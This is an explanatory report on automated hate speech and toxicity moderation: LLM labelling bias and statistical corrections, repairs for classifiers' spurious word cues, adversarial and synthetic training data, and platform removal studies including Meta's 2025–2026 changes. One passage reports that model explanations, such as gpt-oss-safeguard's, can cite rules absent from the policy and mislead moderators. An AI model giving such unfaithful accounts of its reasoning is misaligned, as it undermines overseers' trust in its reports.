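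Correcting for average error rates fails for the same reason. The standard method divides the measured slope by recall minus the false positive rate, which is about 0.46 for Haiku. This correction would work if error rates were the same at every depth, so that errors only weakened the trend. Here, it more than doubles the false rise, from 0.93 to 2.02.

### A correction with a small human sample

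The study's own solution, called Threadsafe, uses the model only to make human labelling more efficient. It starts with a small batch of human labels and fits a simple statistical model that predicts each comment's human label from the language model's answer, the scores of a few cheap classifiers and the comment's place in the thread. It then picks more comments for people to label, favouring those that affect the slope most and are hardest to predict. After each round it refits the predictions. Leaving aside details of the first batch, the estimate is

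slope = Σ wᵢpᵢ + Σ wᵢ(zᵢ − pᵢ)/πᵢ

where pᵢ is the predicted chance that comment i is toxic, zᵢ its human label and πᵢ the known probability of picking it. The first sum covers all comments and the second only those that people labelled.

Suppose the prediction for a comment is 0.3, people judge it harmless, and it had a 1 in 50 chance of selection. The prediction was 0.3 too high and the comment represents 50 comments, so it contributes a correction of −15 times its weight. Averaged over all possible samples, these corrections exactly offset the total error of the predictions. A badly biased language model therefore makes the estimate less precise but can't bias it.

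In simulated audits of collections that already had human labels, about 95 percent of the method's 95 percent intervals contained the true value, as they should. With 1,000 labels, the typical margin of error for the news comments was 0.54 points per level, small enough to reject Haiku's rise. With 8,000 labels, it was 0.16 points, too large to distinguish the crowd's slight fall from no trend.

The method recovers what the human raters would have found, so it reproduces their definition of toxicity and their mistakes. It also corrects only the statistic, so a harmless reply that Haiku flagged because it contained "you" four times stays flagged.

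### Errors that cancel

A model can also get the total right because its errors cancel out. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) tested three open models of about 7 billion parameters on 500 tweets, 43 percent of them hateful. Zephyr also labeled 43.0 percent hateful, but it missed 68 of the 215 hateful tweets (31.6 percent) and wrongly flagged 68 of the 285 others (23.9 percent). Mistral and Qwen missed few hateful tweets but labeled 75 and 71 percent of all the tweets hateful.

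Zephyr's total matches on the 500 tweets because its errors happen to cancel when 43 percent of the tweets are hateful, so the match is not evidence that its total would be accurate on other data. On a random stream where 0.29 percent of comments are hateful, the same error rates would make it label 24 percent as hateful.

Kotte tried three other prompts, and none fixed the errors in all three models. Asking Zephyr to reason first cut the share of hateful tweets it missed to 20 percent, but its total rose to 47 percent, so the better detector now looked worse. These models are small, and larger ones make fewer mistakes, but the arithmetic applies to any labeller.

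### When models label data for smaller classifiers

Because large models are expensive to run on every comment, a developer may have one label a training set and then train a small classifier on the labels. The small classifier can learn only what the labels contain. Of the 215 tweets Zephyr called hateful, 68 were harmless, so nearly a third of the positive examples in such a training set would be wrong, even though Zephyr called exactly the right number of tweets hateful.

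How Haiku's errors affect a small classifier trained on its labels depends on whether the errors follow a pattern. Suppose the small classifier could use only the number of "you"s in a comment. Haiku mislabels 12 percent of the harmless comments without "you" as toxic, but "not toxic" is still the likelier label, so the small classifier would learn not to flag these comments and would avoid Haiku's errors. However, Haiku mislabels just over half of the harmless comments with four or more "you"s as toxic, so the small classifier would learn to flag all of them.

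A real classifier uses more than one word, so the effect would be less extreme, but in the same direction. Training tends to smooth out scattered mistakes in the labels and preserve consistent ones. The blood-cell study described earlier found something similar with human labels, where image classifiers mostly reproduced the differences between the sets of labels they had learned from. If the developer then tests the small classifier on comments labelled by the same large model, copying the large model's bias raises the classifier's score.

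### Old problems and new ones

The greatest advantage of language models is that they don't depend on one collection of examples. When Paschalides and colleagues trained two ordinary classifiers on one dataset and tested them on others, macro-averaged F1 fell by up to 54 points. A language model can follow a written policy instead, so a few arguments about football commentators won't lead it to treat the word "football" as a sign of sexism. A site still needs real examples of rare categories to test the model, but far fewer than it would need for training.

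Large language models still lose precision when harmful posts are rare. On Bluesky, where 2.7 percent of posts broke a rule, Gemini had a precision of 55 percent, and its results imply that it wrongly flagged about 1.5 percent of acceptable posts. With the same recall and false positive rate, its precision would be about 11 percent for a category as rare as hate speech on Twitter.

Borderline comments also remain hard to judge. Majumdar and colleagues had two people review Bluesky posts on which Gemma 4 and another open model, Qwen 3.5, disagreed, and decide which model had judged each post better. The two people agreed little with each other (kappa = 0.27). For one crude post about Christ, one person preferred Gemma's label, "intolerance", while the other accepted both that and Qwen's label, "rude".

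Some of the difficulties are new. Jigsaw could trace the problem with "gay" to its training data by counting words, and then add harmless examples. A site that rents a language model can't inspect the model's training data this way, and the site may not learn of a bias such as the one about "you" until someone runs an experiment.

Models' explanations can also be misleading. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's written reasoning may contain made-up material, including rules that are not in the policy it received. When Chance and Chang added definitions to the prompt, the models' explanations used many more words from the definitions, even for models whose decisions got worse. A moderator who sees the right clause quoted in support of a removal can easily assume that the model applied it.

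## Which repairs work?

When a classifier relies on artefacts, its developer can collect better examples and labels, or add harmless comments that contain the misleading words, as Jigsaw did for "gay". The developer can also start from the existing training set and hide words in it, change what the model learns from it, or extend it with comments invented by people or language models.

Nearly every repair improves some score. A good repair should also help on comments that someone else collected differently, and it shouldn't make the classifier miss more real attacks on the groups it is meant to protect. A repair is even more useful if the developer doesn't need to know the artefact beforehand.

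### Hiding misleading words

The simplest repair is to remove misleading words from the training comments. Ramponi and Tonelli (2022), in *Features or Spurious Artifacts?*, tried this on English posts from Reddit, Twitter, Gab and Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. They chose datasets whose builders had mostly avoided keyword searches, and 5 to 11 percent of the posts in each were hateful.

To find candidate words, they calculated pointwise mutual information, a measure of how strongly a word goes with a label:

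PMI = log( p(word, hateful) / (p(word) × p(hateful)) )

The fraction is how many times more likely a post with the word is to be hateful than an average post. If 75 percent of posts with a group's name are hateful, but only 1 percent of all posts are, the fraction is 75. Ramponi and Tonelli averaged the scores across the four platforms, and two annotators sorted the top 200 words and word pieces by hand. The annotators kept slurs and words such as "filthy" as real evidence. The rest were neutral group names, such as "muslims" and "women", or unrelated words, such as "country" and "kids".

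The researchers then trained BERT after either deleting the misleading words or masking them (replacing them with a placeholder). After deletion, BERT can use the words next to a missing name as a new shortcut. After masking, much of the association with hate shifts to the placeholder, which does no harm later because no real post contains it. The table shows the average results for the twelve cases in which the training and test posts came from different platforms.

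| Change to the training posts | Macro-averaged F1 | False positive rate on posts naming a group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.0% | 23.6% |
| Group names deleted | 62.6% | 17.2% |
| Group names masked | 62.0% | 11.8% |
| Other misleading words deleted | 63.9% | 25.6% |
| Other misleading words masked | 63.9% | 23.2% |

Masking group names lowered the false positive rate in all twelve cases, but it also lowered F1 in eleven. Hiding the other words barely helped. Ramponi and Tonelli conclude that fairness to the named groups is easier to achieve than robustness on a new platform. The way they chose words may be part of the reason. Averaging across platforms gives low scores to words that are misleading on only one of them, such as "RT" (for "retweet"), and these are the words most likely to cause errors on other platforms.

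F1 fell even though there were fewer false alarms about groups, which suggests that the classifier was missing more hate. Whether that is acceptable depends on the base rate and on what the site does with the flags. Suppose 0.29 percent of comments are hateful, and a repair cuts a classifier's false positive rate from 1 to 0.5 percent and its recall from 80 to 70 percent. Precision rises from 19 to 29 percent. A site that deletes flagged comments would probably accept this, but a site that uses the scores for triage would lose more than it gained.

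Sorting the words by hand also matters. Schäfer, Heid and Klinger (2024) automated this step in *Hierarchical Adversarial Correction to Mitigate Identity Term Bias in Toxicity Detection* by masking every word strongly associated with a group in Civil Comments. This hid 751 words, including "world" and "europe", and F1 for toxic comments fell from 64 to 55 percent.

### Penalising reliance on a word

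Instead of hiding a group's name, a developer can leave it in and discourage the model from relying on it. Kennedy and colleagues did this for their 25 group words by adding a term to the loss, the number that training tries to make as small as possible:

loss = classification loss + α × Σ φ(w)²

The classification loss is the usual gap between the model's scores and the labels. The sum covers every listed word w in the comment. The word's importance, φ(w), is how much the hate score falls when a program blanks out the word, averaged over several versions of the comment in which a language model has rewritten the nearby words. The average isolates what the word contributes in any context, so the classifier can still learn that certain combinations of a listed word and other words are hateful.

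Squaring the effect means the penalty applies whether the effect raises or lowers the score, and is largest for large effects. α sets the penalty's strength. If blanking out a name lowers the score by 2 on average and α is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × 2² = 0.4. Halving the name's effect cuts the penalty to 0.1.

| BERT trained on Gab posts | Precision | Recall | Harmless news articles flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
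| No repair | 70% | 67% | 22% |
| Group words deleted | 68% | 60% | 10% |
| Penalty, α = 0.1 | 70% | 69% | 17% |
| Penalty, α = 1 | 64% | 69% | 10% |

The stronger penalty reduced false alarms on news articles as much as deleting the words did, without the loss of recall, but it lowered precision somewhat on Gab. Testing on harmless news articles doesn't measure whether the classifier still catches attacks on another platform.

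Bose and colleagues ran a harder test, training on one hate speech dataset and testing on another for all six such pairings of three datasets. Kennedy's method averaged a macro F1 of 54.3 percent with its full word list and 56.0 percent with words chosen for each dataset, both below the 57.3 percent of BERT without repair. The list alone did not account for the low scores, since the averages were between 57.6 and 58.8 percent when Bose and colleagues combined it with another published list and measured importance in other ways.

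A newer comparison is more favourable to penalties, though its test comments come from the same collections as its training data. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) first tried six other repairs on BERT, and none improved every measure of fairness. One of them adds copies of the training comments with the group's name swapped for another. After this repair, swapping "black" and "white" words in a Civil Comments post changed BERT's score by 0.5 points out of 100 on average, down from 3.2. However, the gap between the miss rates for comments about the two groups grew from 10 to 18 points, which swap tests alone would not have shown.

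Penalising classifiers for relying on group words consistently narrowed the differences in miss rates for race, gender and religion, usually with little or no loss of accuracy. Wang and colleagues chose the penalty's strength based on fairness as well as accuracy, which they think explains why some earlier studies had worse results.

For a language model, the corresponding repair is a change to the prompt. Adding a fairness instruction for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, roughly halved the effect of swapping religions on its scores, but its accuracy became slightly more uneven between religions.

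### Finding the words automatically

A list of group names doesn't cover misleading words such as "football", so Bose and colleagues designed D-Ref, which looks for such words in the mistakes a classifier makes on a new platform. After each pass through the training data, D-Ref runs the classifier on about 1,000 labelled comments from the new platform. It picks out words that weighed heavily in wrong flags but not in correct ones, and keeps those that the classifier also strongly associates with hate in the training data. It does the same for missed hate, looking for words that the classifier treats as signs of harmlessness. The next pass penalises the classifier for relying on any of these words.

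In one case, the classifier flagged a comment about young women with cancer, apparently because of the word "females". D-Ref put "females" on its list, and the repaired classifier did not flag the comment.

The overall gain was small. D-Ref alone averaged 58.4 to 58.9 percent, depending on how it measured importance, and reached 59.0 percent when combined with the published lists. That is 1.7 points better than no repair and 0.2 points better than the best result with the lists alone. Results for a single combination of datasets often varied by more than this between training runs.

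D-Ref would also be hard to use for a rare category. Its three datasets contained many hateful comments, but 1,000 random comments from a stream like Twitter's would include only about three. With so few correct flags to compare against, the program would have little basis for sparing words that are real evidence of hate. Even in the experiment, its lists included "kill", "genocide" and "savage". A developer who has a good labelled sample from the new platform might do better to add it to the training data. Parent and colleagues gained 10 points or more that way, although with different datasets and simpler classifiers.

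*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) looks for shortcuts without a list or a second platform. A language model reads unlabelled training comments and proposes patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false. Statistical tests keep only the patterns that correlate with a label in two separate parts of the data. Another language model then edits comments to remove a pattern while preserving their meaning. If the classifier's score drops reliably, the classifier was using that pattern.

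This last step shows which of a dataset's artefacts a particular classifier has learned. Counting words can't show this, because two models can learn different artefacts from the same examples. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, BERT relied on nine of ten patterns in the data, while RoBERTa, a similar model with the same training examples, relied on six.

To repair the classifier, Ravuru and Srivastava retrain its final layer on a sample in which each pattern is equally common among toxic and harmless comments. They report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy for any combination of a label and a group, such as toxic comments that mention Muslims. This measure counts both missed attacks and false alarms. On Civil Comments it was 70.1 percent, the same as for a method that needs people to label the groups.

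Methods that need fewer resources come close. In *Let Samples Speak* (2025), ordinary training reached 57.1 percent accuracy on the worst group and 92.3 percent on average. Training a second time, with more weight on the examples the first model got wrong, raised worst-group accuracy to 69.3 percent and lowered average accuracy to 91.1 percent. If most of the extra errors are wrong flags, this drop would be a serious drawback for a rare category.

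UNMASK's main advantage is that a person can read the patterns and reject any that the site's policy treats as real evidence. But the search used 5,000 comments, split evenly between the labels. The same search for threats would need about 2,500 examples of threats, five times as many as Jigsaw's Wikipedia data contain.

### Making the group unreadable

Schäfer and colleagues tried to remove information about groups from inside the model. BERT's encoder turns a comment into a list of numbers, and a small classifier uses these numbers to predict toxicity. The researchers added other small classifiers that try to tell from the same numbers which group the comment mentions. Training improves all the small classifiers but adjusts the encoder to help the toxicity classifier and hinder the others:

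θ ← θ − η × (gradient of toxicity loss − λ × gradient of group loss)

θ stands for the encoder's weights and η for the size of each adjustment. A gradient is the direction in which a loss grows fastest, so subtracting the first gradient makes toxicity easier to predict. The minus sign before λ reverses this effect for the group, making it harder to predict, and a larger λ strengthens the reversal. In some versions, the encoder could still represent that a comment mentions some group, but training discouraged it from representing which one.

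These models kept an F1 of 63 to 64 percent on Civil Comments, the same as without the repair. To test them on unfamiliar targets, Schäfer and colleagues removed all comments about religion from the training data and tested on comments about religion. The repaired models had an F1 of 58 or 59 percent, compared with 57 percent for the original. This gain could be chance, since they trained each model only once. On other datasets, the repaired models did no better on average than the original.

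The small gain is unsurprising, because the encoder apparently held little information about the groups to begin with. Before the repair, the classifier for the 24 groups had an average F1 of 7 percent. Afterwards it had 5 percent in one version and 8 percent in another. The method also needs group labels for the training comments, so it can't remove an artefact that nobody has labelled.

### Examples written to fool the model

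Another approach is to attack a classifier to find its weaknesses. *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019) describes an early project in which people wrote offensive messages that a classifier would miss. Their messages contained fewer words from a list of offensive terms than messages collected in the ordinary way.

Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from the Worst*, applied the idea to hate speech on a larger scale. They trained RoBERTa on 11 public datasets and had 20 trained annotators write comments that it would misjudge. They retrained it with the new comments and repeated the process, for four rounds in total. From the second round on, half of the entries were minimal edits of other entries that reversed the correct label, for example by changing the target of an attack from Black people to the local council. A word that appears in both versions can't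 predict the label by itself.

The final dataset has 41,255 entries, 54 percent of them hateful. The first model misjudged 54.7 percent of the entries in its round, and the fourth misjudged 27.7 percent. Part of this drop may come from the minimal edits, because annotators wrote them without seeing the model's answers. But the error rate also fell between the second and fourth rounds, which both included such edits, from 34.3 to 27.7 percent, even as the annotators grew more skilled.

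Accuracy on HateCheck rose from 60 to 95 percent. After the first round of new examples, the model caught more hate but got worse on harmless sentences, classifying only 67 percent of them correctly. The final model classified 93 percent of them correctly. However, the annotators had received a list of known weaknesses to exploit, much like those HateCheck tests, and 21 entries matched HateCheck sentences almost exactly. The 95 percent is therefore partly a result of training on examples similar to the test.

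The project also produced its own artefacts. Some annotators reused a template and changed only the group. This made those entries easy to classify, so Vidgen and colleagues banned templates after the second round. They also found that the model did well on new entries by annotators whose work it had trained on, but much worse on entries by others. From then on, about half of each test set came from annotators who had written none of the training examples.

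Bose and colleagues provide a more independent check, since their experiments include this dataset. On HatEval, a collection of tweets about women and immigrants, BERT had a macro F1 of 63.3 percent after training on the written examples and 52.6 percent after training on Waseem and Hovy's tweets. On Waseem and Hovy's tweets, it scored 60.3 percent after training on the written examples and 67.5 percent after training on HatEval, even though HatEval is less than a third the size of the written set. In that second test, similar subject matter seems to have helped more than difficult examples. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) cites an earlier experiment in which training on one round of such examples improved results only on other tests that people had written to fool a model.

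### Examples written by language models

Language models can write training examples far more cheaply than annotators can, but results have been mixed since Juuti and colleagues used GPT-2 to generate threats. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2021) reported that adding large numbers of generated examples significantly improved classifiers' results on new data. *Generation-Based Data Augmentation for Offensive Language Detection* (Casula and Tonelli, 2023) tested several methods on four datasets and found the gains unreliable. Generated examples also had unpredictable effects on lexical bias, the link between particular words and the label.

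Newer language models are not reliably better than simpler methods at producing extra training examples. Casula and Tonelli (2025), in *On the Impact of Hate Speech Synthetic Data on Model Fairness*, generated examples for neglected targets such as disabled and older people. Results differed greatly between groups, and simpler ways of varying existing comments sometimes worked better than advanced language models. In *ToxiGAN* (2026), translating comments into another language and back gave competitive results, while examples from models such as GPT-4 helped less consistently. One possible reason is that safety training keeps models from writing truly toxic comments, which would be a particular problem for violent threats.

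The variety and balance of training data seem to matter more than its volume. *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection* (2025) tested synthetic posts that recombine known phrases evenly, so that a classifier can learn a phrase's meaning separately from its usual context. Training on these posts improved results on new expressions without worsening results on the original data.

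The largest recent test, *PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), also aimed for balance. It used eight language models to produce 67,000 training examples spread evenly over 34 groups, and tested detectors on four outside datasets, three of them mainly real posts. Training on the generated examples raised the average F1 of Llama 3.1 8B from 70.7 to 78.4 percent, and that of a detector built on Vidgen's examples from 75.2 to 78.1 percent. When detectors had done badly on a group, training on all 34 groups worked better than training on examples about that group alone.

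The new examples improved results on data from other sources, but those results are not clearly better than what existing human-written data can achieve. Cardiff-RoBERTa, an older open detector, averaged 78.5 percent on the same four datasets without the new examples, though it may have trained on some of that data. The F1 scores also come from datasets with a high share of hate speech, so they don't measure how many harmless comments the detectors would flag on a news site.

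Generated text also introduces new artefacts. PersonaHate notes that GPT-4's examples in an earlier dataset were often formulaic, while another model's included unfinished sentences and fragments of forum replies. Using the same eight models for both hateful and harmless examples keeps a classifier from separating them just by telling machine-written text from human text, but it doesn't ensure that the examples resemble what people write.

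### Scarcity and its symptoms

Masking, penalties, UNMASK and the attempt to make groups unreadable all use only the hateful comments already in the training set. They can stop a classifier from treating a name as proof of hate, but they can't teach it a kind of threat that none of its examples contain. D-Ref uses extra labelled comments, but mainly to find words to penalise. These methods treat the effects of having few hateful examples, mostly false alarms. Reducing false alarms is still valuable because they largely determine precision for a rare category.

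Writing or generating examples partly addresses scarcity, but a project has to ask for the rare category explicitly. Only 606 of the 22,262 hateful entries in Vidgen's dataset are threats, not many more than the 478 in Jigsaw's Wikipedia data. The number of threats fell from 376 in the second round to 148 in the third and 82 in the fourth, as annotators began to take their ideas from real hateful posts. Threats also fooled the models less often than any other type of hate, in 18 percent of cases compared with 46 percent for implicit hostility, so annotators who wanted to beat the model had little reason to write more of them.

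If a project had its writers or a language model produce a thousand threats, the classifier would learn only the kinds of threat they produced. To find other kinds, someone still has to search real comments and label them.

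## What happens to borderline comments on real platforms?

Even when a score leaves it unclear whether a comment breaks the rule, the site has to delete the comment or leave it up. Suppose a classifier is well calibrated, so that 70 of every 100 comments with a score of 0.7 break the rule. If the site deletes every comment that scores above 0.6, it deletes all 100, including 30 harmless ones. If it raises the threshold to 0.8, it leaves all 100 up, including the 70 that break the rule. No threshold avoids both errors, because all 100 comments have the same score.

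### Choosing which error to make

The best threshold depends on how bad the site considers each error. Call the probability that a comment breaks the rule p, the cost of a wrongful removal R and the cost of a miss M. Deleting the comment costs (1 − p)R on average, and leaving it up costs pM. Deletion is the cheaper choice when

p > R / (R + M)

A site that considers a wrongful removal four times as bad as a miss should delete comments whose probability of being harmful is above 0.8. If it considers a missed death threat nine times as bad as a wrongful removal, it should delete possible threats above 0.1, even though nine in ten comments at that threshold are harmless. These thresholds apply only if the scores are real probabilities. Raw scores such as Perspective's often aren't, because the share of comments with a given score that are harmful depends on the base rate.

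Wrongful removals and missed harmful comments affect different people. When a site wrongly removes a comment, the writer loses the comment and sometimes the account, and other readers never learn what they missed. When a site leaves a harmful comment up, it hurts the person or group under attack and anyone else who reads it. The site chooses the threshold for removal, but neither error does the site much harm unless advertisers leave or a regulator fines it.

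Some platforms hide borderline comments instead of deleting them or leaving them visible. In 2022, Facebook had two thresholds for comments that might threaten or incite violence. It hid comments that fell between the two unless readers changed a setting to show all comments. It deleted comments above the higher threshold and warned the writer, whom it also suspended for a day if they had a recent violation.

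### How people react to a deletion

*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) used these thresholds to measure how moderation affects later behaviour. Cheng worked at Meta, Facebook's parent company. The data covered 412 million public comments in English by 1.3 million American adults over three months.

Because a randomised experiment would have meant deliberately leaving some threats up, the researchers used a regression discontinuity design, which compares comments that scored just above a threshold with comments that scored just below it. The two groups are nearly alike, but Facebook deletes far more of the comments above the deletion threshold, so a sudden difference in what happens next is probably due to deletion.

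The threshold doesn't settle every case. Facebook may delete a lower-scoring comment after users report it, and other systems can exempt a higher-scoring one. The researchers therefore divided one jump by another:

effect of deletion = jump in later behaviour / jump in the share of comments deleted

For example, if the share of comments deleted rose from 20 to 60 percent at the threshold and writers' later violations fell by 0.05 on average, the effect of a deletion would be 0.05 / 0.4, or about 0.13 fewer violations.

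The table shows the main results. Short threads had at most 20 comments before the one in question, and the writers had no recent violations.

| What the researchers counted | Average just below the threshold | Effect of deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Later comments in a short thread | 27.7 | −13.2 |
| Later comments in a short thread that Facebook hid or deleted | 1.5 | −0.95 |
| The writer's posts and comments in the next week | 13 | −4.6 |
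| The writer's comments in the next week that Facebook hid or deleted | 0.23 | −0.12 |

Deleting a comment also reduced rule-breaking by other people in the thread. On average, Facebook later hid or deleted 0.88 fewer of their comments. The researchers found no clear effect in longer threads. Over four weeks, the effect on how much the original writers posted faded, but the effect on their violations lasted.

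Violations fell partly because people wrote fewer comments. Based on the figures for short threads, Facebook acted on about 5.4 percent of later comments without a deletion and 3.8 percent after a deletion. That is a drop of about 30 percent in the violation rate, compared with a 63 percent drop in the number of violations.

Hiding comments had no significant effect on later violations or on how much people wrote, though it still keeps borderline comments away from most readers. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues point out that hiding might have more effect at a different threshold. Because Facebook already hid comments just below the deletion threshold, the results for deletion compare it with hiding comments rather than with leaving them fully visible.

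The study can't show how many of the deleted comments deserved deletion, because the researchers counted whatever Facebook's own system hid or deleted as a violation, without having anyone read the comments. Some users may have stopped making threats, while others may have learned which words trigger the classifier. Someone warned for a harmless joke might also post less, and the researchers would count that as a success if the person's jokes had been triggering the classifier.

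### Harmless comments that disappear

People who describe abuse are at particular risk of having their posts wrongly removed. A 2024 field study, cited in Tonneau and colleagues' Twitter audit, tested five widely used moderation algorithms, including recent language models, on real posts from a neighbourhood-based social network. The algorithms disproportionately flagged posts as toxic when users described racism they had experienced. Such posts often have to mention hateful language to describe the abuse, and many classifiers confuse mentioning it with using it.

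Human users also flagged these posts disproportionately, so human review doesn't necessarily save borderline posts from removal. In a follow-up experiment, just seeing such a post removed made Black Americans view the community more negatively. Changing how the guidelines present such posts showed promise as a remedy.

People who use reclaimed slurs run a similar risk, since both the classifiers tested with HateCheck and the language models that Chance and Chang tested often misjudged such posts. How many comments these people lose also depends on each site's threshold and on whether a moderator reviews them before deletion.

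### Hateful tweets that stay

In the Twitter audit, 20.4 percent of hateful tweets had disappeared after five months. Even this figure overstates how much Twitter removed, because people also delete their own tweets. Account suspensions, which only Twitter can impose, removed just 8.6 percent of the hateful tweets.

Tonneau and colleagues found that hateful tweets were hardly more likely to disappear than others. After adjusting for differences between tweets, authors and languages, they estimated the gap at 2.6 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. The gap was 29 points for scams and 17 for adult content.

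The audit found no sign that Twitter prioritized removing the clearest and most dangerous hateful tweets over borderline ones. Neither violent tweets nor those that annotators had flagged with the most confidence were more likely to disappear than other hateful tweets. Hateful tweets that quickly attracted likes and replies were, if anything, less likely to disappear. The researchers could have detected only large differences because the sample contained so few hateful tweets, so Twitter may still have given some priority to severe cases.

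The audit's annotators agreed less about scams than about hate speech, yet Twitter removed far more scams, so difficulty in judging the text doesn't explain the gap either. One possible reason is that scammers often run many similar accounts, which software can detect without classifying the text of any single tweet.

Elon Musk bought Twitter during the five months, which makes it harder to tell who was responsible for the low removal rate. Tonneau and colleagues attribute it mainly to the previous management, because its team remained for about a month and still didn't promptly remove even the most obvious violent hate. Earlier removal rates also seem to have been low. Another researcher had found that 3.6 percent of hateful English tweets from 2020 were gone after a month, and according to leaked documents, Facebook removed about 5 percent of hateful content in 2021.

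German law at the time threatened platforms with fines of up to €50 million, but hateful German tweets were no more likely to disappear than those in other languages. The researchers suggest this was because the authorities had fined companies for poor reporting and procedures rather than for leaving hateful content up.

### How many moderators would it take?

Tonneau and colleagues used the same tweets to simulate triage. They ranked the tweets by hate score and early likes, replies and shares, and had simulated moderators start at the top. They calculated how much the moderators would reduce later engagement with hateful tweets, using engagement to approximate how many people see a tweet.

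The simulated system prevented an average of 24.5 percent of exposure to hate across six languages when it used the number of moderators the company reported for each language. English, French and German had enough moderators to reduce exposure meaningfully, but the effect was close to zero in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese. A large reduction would have required about 1,000 moderators in German and at least ten times as many in Arabic, partly because classifiers rank Arabic tweets less well.

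The staffing numbers come from a report covering August to October 2023, a year after the tweets were posted and after Twitter had changed owners. The 24.5 percent is therefore an estimate of how the 2023 team would have handled one day's tweets from 2022, not a measurement of what Twitter achieved in 2022.

The researchers also estimated the price of doing better, at $20 an hour adjusted for local prices.

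| Preventing 80 percent of exposure to hate | Annual cost | Maximum fine under the law they compare |
|---|---|---|
| English tweets worldwide | 1.3% of global revenue | 10% of global revenue (UK) |
| German tweets | $21 million | €50 million (Germany) |
| All eight languages | 7.9% of global revenue | 10% of global revenue (UK) |

Twitter's revenue in 2021 was $5.08 billion, so 1.3 percent would be about $66 million a year. The 1.3 percent estimate is uncertain, with a range from 0.3 to 1.7 percent, and it assumes that moderators act soon after people post. A slower team would prevent less, because many people would already have seen the tweets.

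Tonneau and colleagues conclude from this that hate persists because of how platforms spend their money, not because of technical limits. They want software to choose what moderators see first and people to make the decisions, with several independent reviews to reduce mistakes. They argue that letting software decide alone leaves more hate online and removes more legitimate speech.

The financial argument works only if regulators impose large fines, and the researchers acknowledge that enforcement has lagged. The technical argument rests mostly on older classifiers and a single prompt for GPT-5.1. The newer Gemini 3.5 found far more of the rule-breaking posts on Bluesky than the site's own moderation did, but nearly half of its flags were wrong. This result supports using the model to select posts for human review more than it supports automatic deletion.

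### Meta's choice in January 2025

In January 2025, Meta openly chose to miss more violations in order to remove fewer acceptable comments. According to Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech*, the company focused its automated systems on severe violations, such as drugs and terrorism, and said it would review lesser ones only after a user reported them. It also lifted some restrictions on speech about immigrants, women and transgender people, so some comments that had counted as hate speech were now allowed, whatever score a classifier gave them.

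Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) reported that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by half, while the prevalence of violating content was largely unchanged in most areas. Its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction in mistakes at more than 75 percent. Social Media Today objected that fewer mistakes didn't mean better moderation, because Meta was also taking action against a smaller amount of hateful content.

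The objection follows from simple arithmetic:

wrongful removals = all removals × (1 − precision)

If a platform removes half as much content with the same precision, it makes half as many wrongful removals, even if its classifiers haven't improved. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* reports that automatic removals fell from 35 million in the six months before the change to 17.2 million in the six months after. That alone would account for the first halving of wrongful removals, if the mistakes and removals covered the same kinds of content. A drop of more than 75 percent in wrongful removals suggests that precision also improved, as it should when a platform stops acting on its least certain cases.

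User reports filled little of the gap, rising only from 3 million to 3.5 million, according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. The group had collected nearly 8 million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of the US House of Representatives. It found that after the change, threats of violence rose from 1,800 to 7,600, and hateful comments from 6,900 to more than 30,000. Meta disputed the group's findings about abuse of lawmakers.

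The total number of comments also rose, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million, because Meta had started recommending more political content. The share containing threats rose from 0.08 to 0.14 percent, and the hateful share from about 0.31 to 0.54 percent. Each share grew by roughly 70 percent, much less than the fourfold increase in the headline, but a lawmaker reading the comments would still have seen four times as many threats.

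The comparison can't separate the effect of weaker moderation from the effect of showing political posts to new people. The counts also come from language models, with a reported accuracy of about 79 percent after manual checks. That figure presumably refers to the flagged comments, because one wrong label in five across all the comments would mean far more errors than threats.

### Language models take over the reviews

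Meta (2026) announced in March that more advanced AI systems would take over much of its moderation once they consistently outperformed existing methods. By June, language models had replaced people for about half of review requests, and Meta aimed to reach at least 90 percent in some categories by the end of the year, according to the Financial Times, as cited in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026). Meta told the Financial Times that its models made 13 percent fewer errors than human reviewers and caught 10 percent more violations.

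The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* adds that the shift should save billions of dollars a year, though Meta denies that cost is the reason. Meta also expects language models to cover more languages and to handle satire and changing slang better than its older classifiers did. If Meta is right, language models would help most with the comments that older systems were worst at classifying.

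Meta employees gave the Guardian a different account in November 2026. According to Harrison Dupré's (2026) summary in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, they said that the systems often wrongly removed posts and had trouble with nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and that users found it harder than before to get mistakes fixed. Heer (2026), in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*, quotes the Guardian's report that some teams had lost half or two thirds of their staff.

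*Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in all of 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. The rise may reflect more wrongful takedowns, but a group like this also hears of more cases as it becomes better known.

Some of the best-known recent errors did not involve judging a comment. Instagram suspended the account of No Kings, an American protest movement, for about 90 minutes during a national day of action in October 2026. Meta first blamed unusually high activity, then said its security systems had reacted to an AI tool reading profiles in bursts. In Brazil, President Lula's campaign complained that automatic translation had turned a comment calling the rival candidate a "future prisoner" into one calling him a "future president".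 These cases are evidence of hasty automation in general, but not of how well a language model recognises hate speech.

### What an average leaves out

Meta's claim and its employees' complaints could both be true, because an average mostly reflects common cases. If Meta tests its models on 990 decisions about common problems, such as scams and nudity, and 10 about violent threats, the threats make up only 1% of the average.

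| | Mistakes on common problems | Mistakes on threats | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 98 | 2 | 100 |
| Language models | 81 | 6 | 87 |

The models make 13 percent fewer mistakes overall but three times as many on threats. The same could happen with comments in a language few users speak, counterspeech, or reclaimed slurs.

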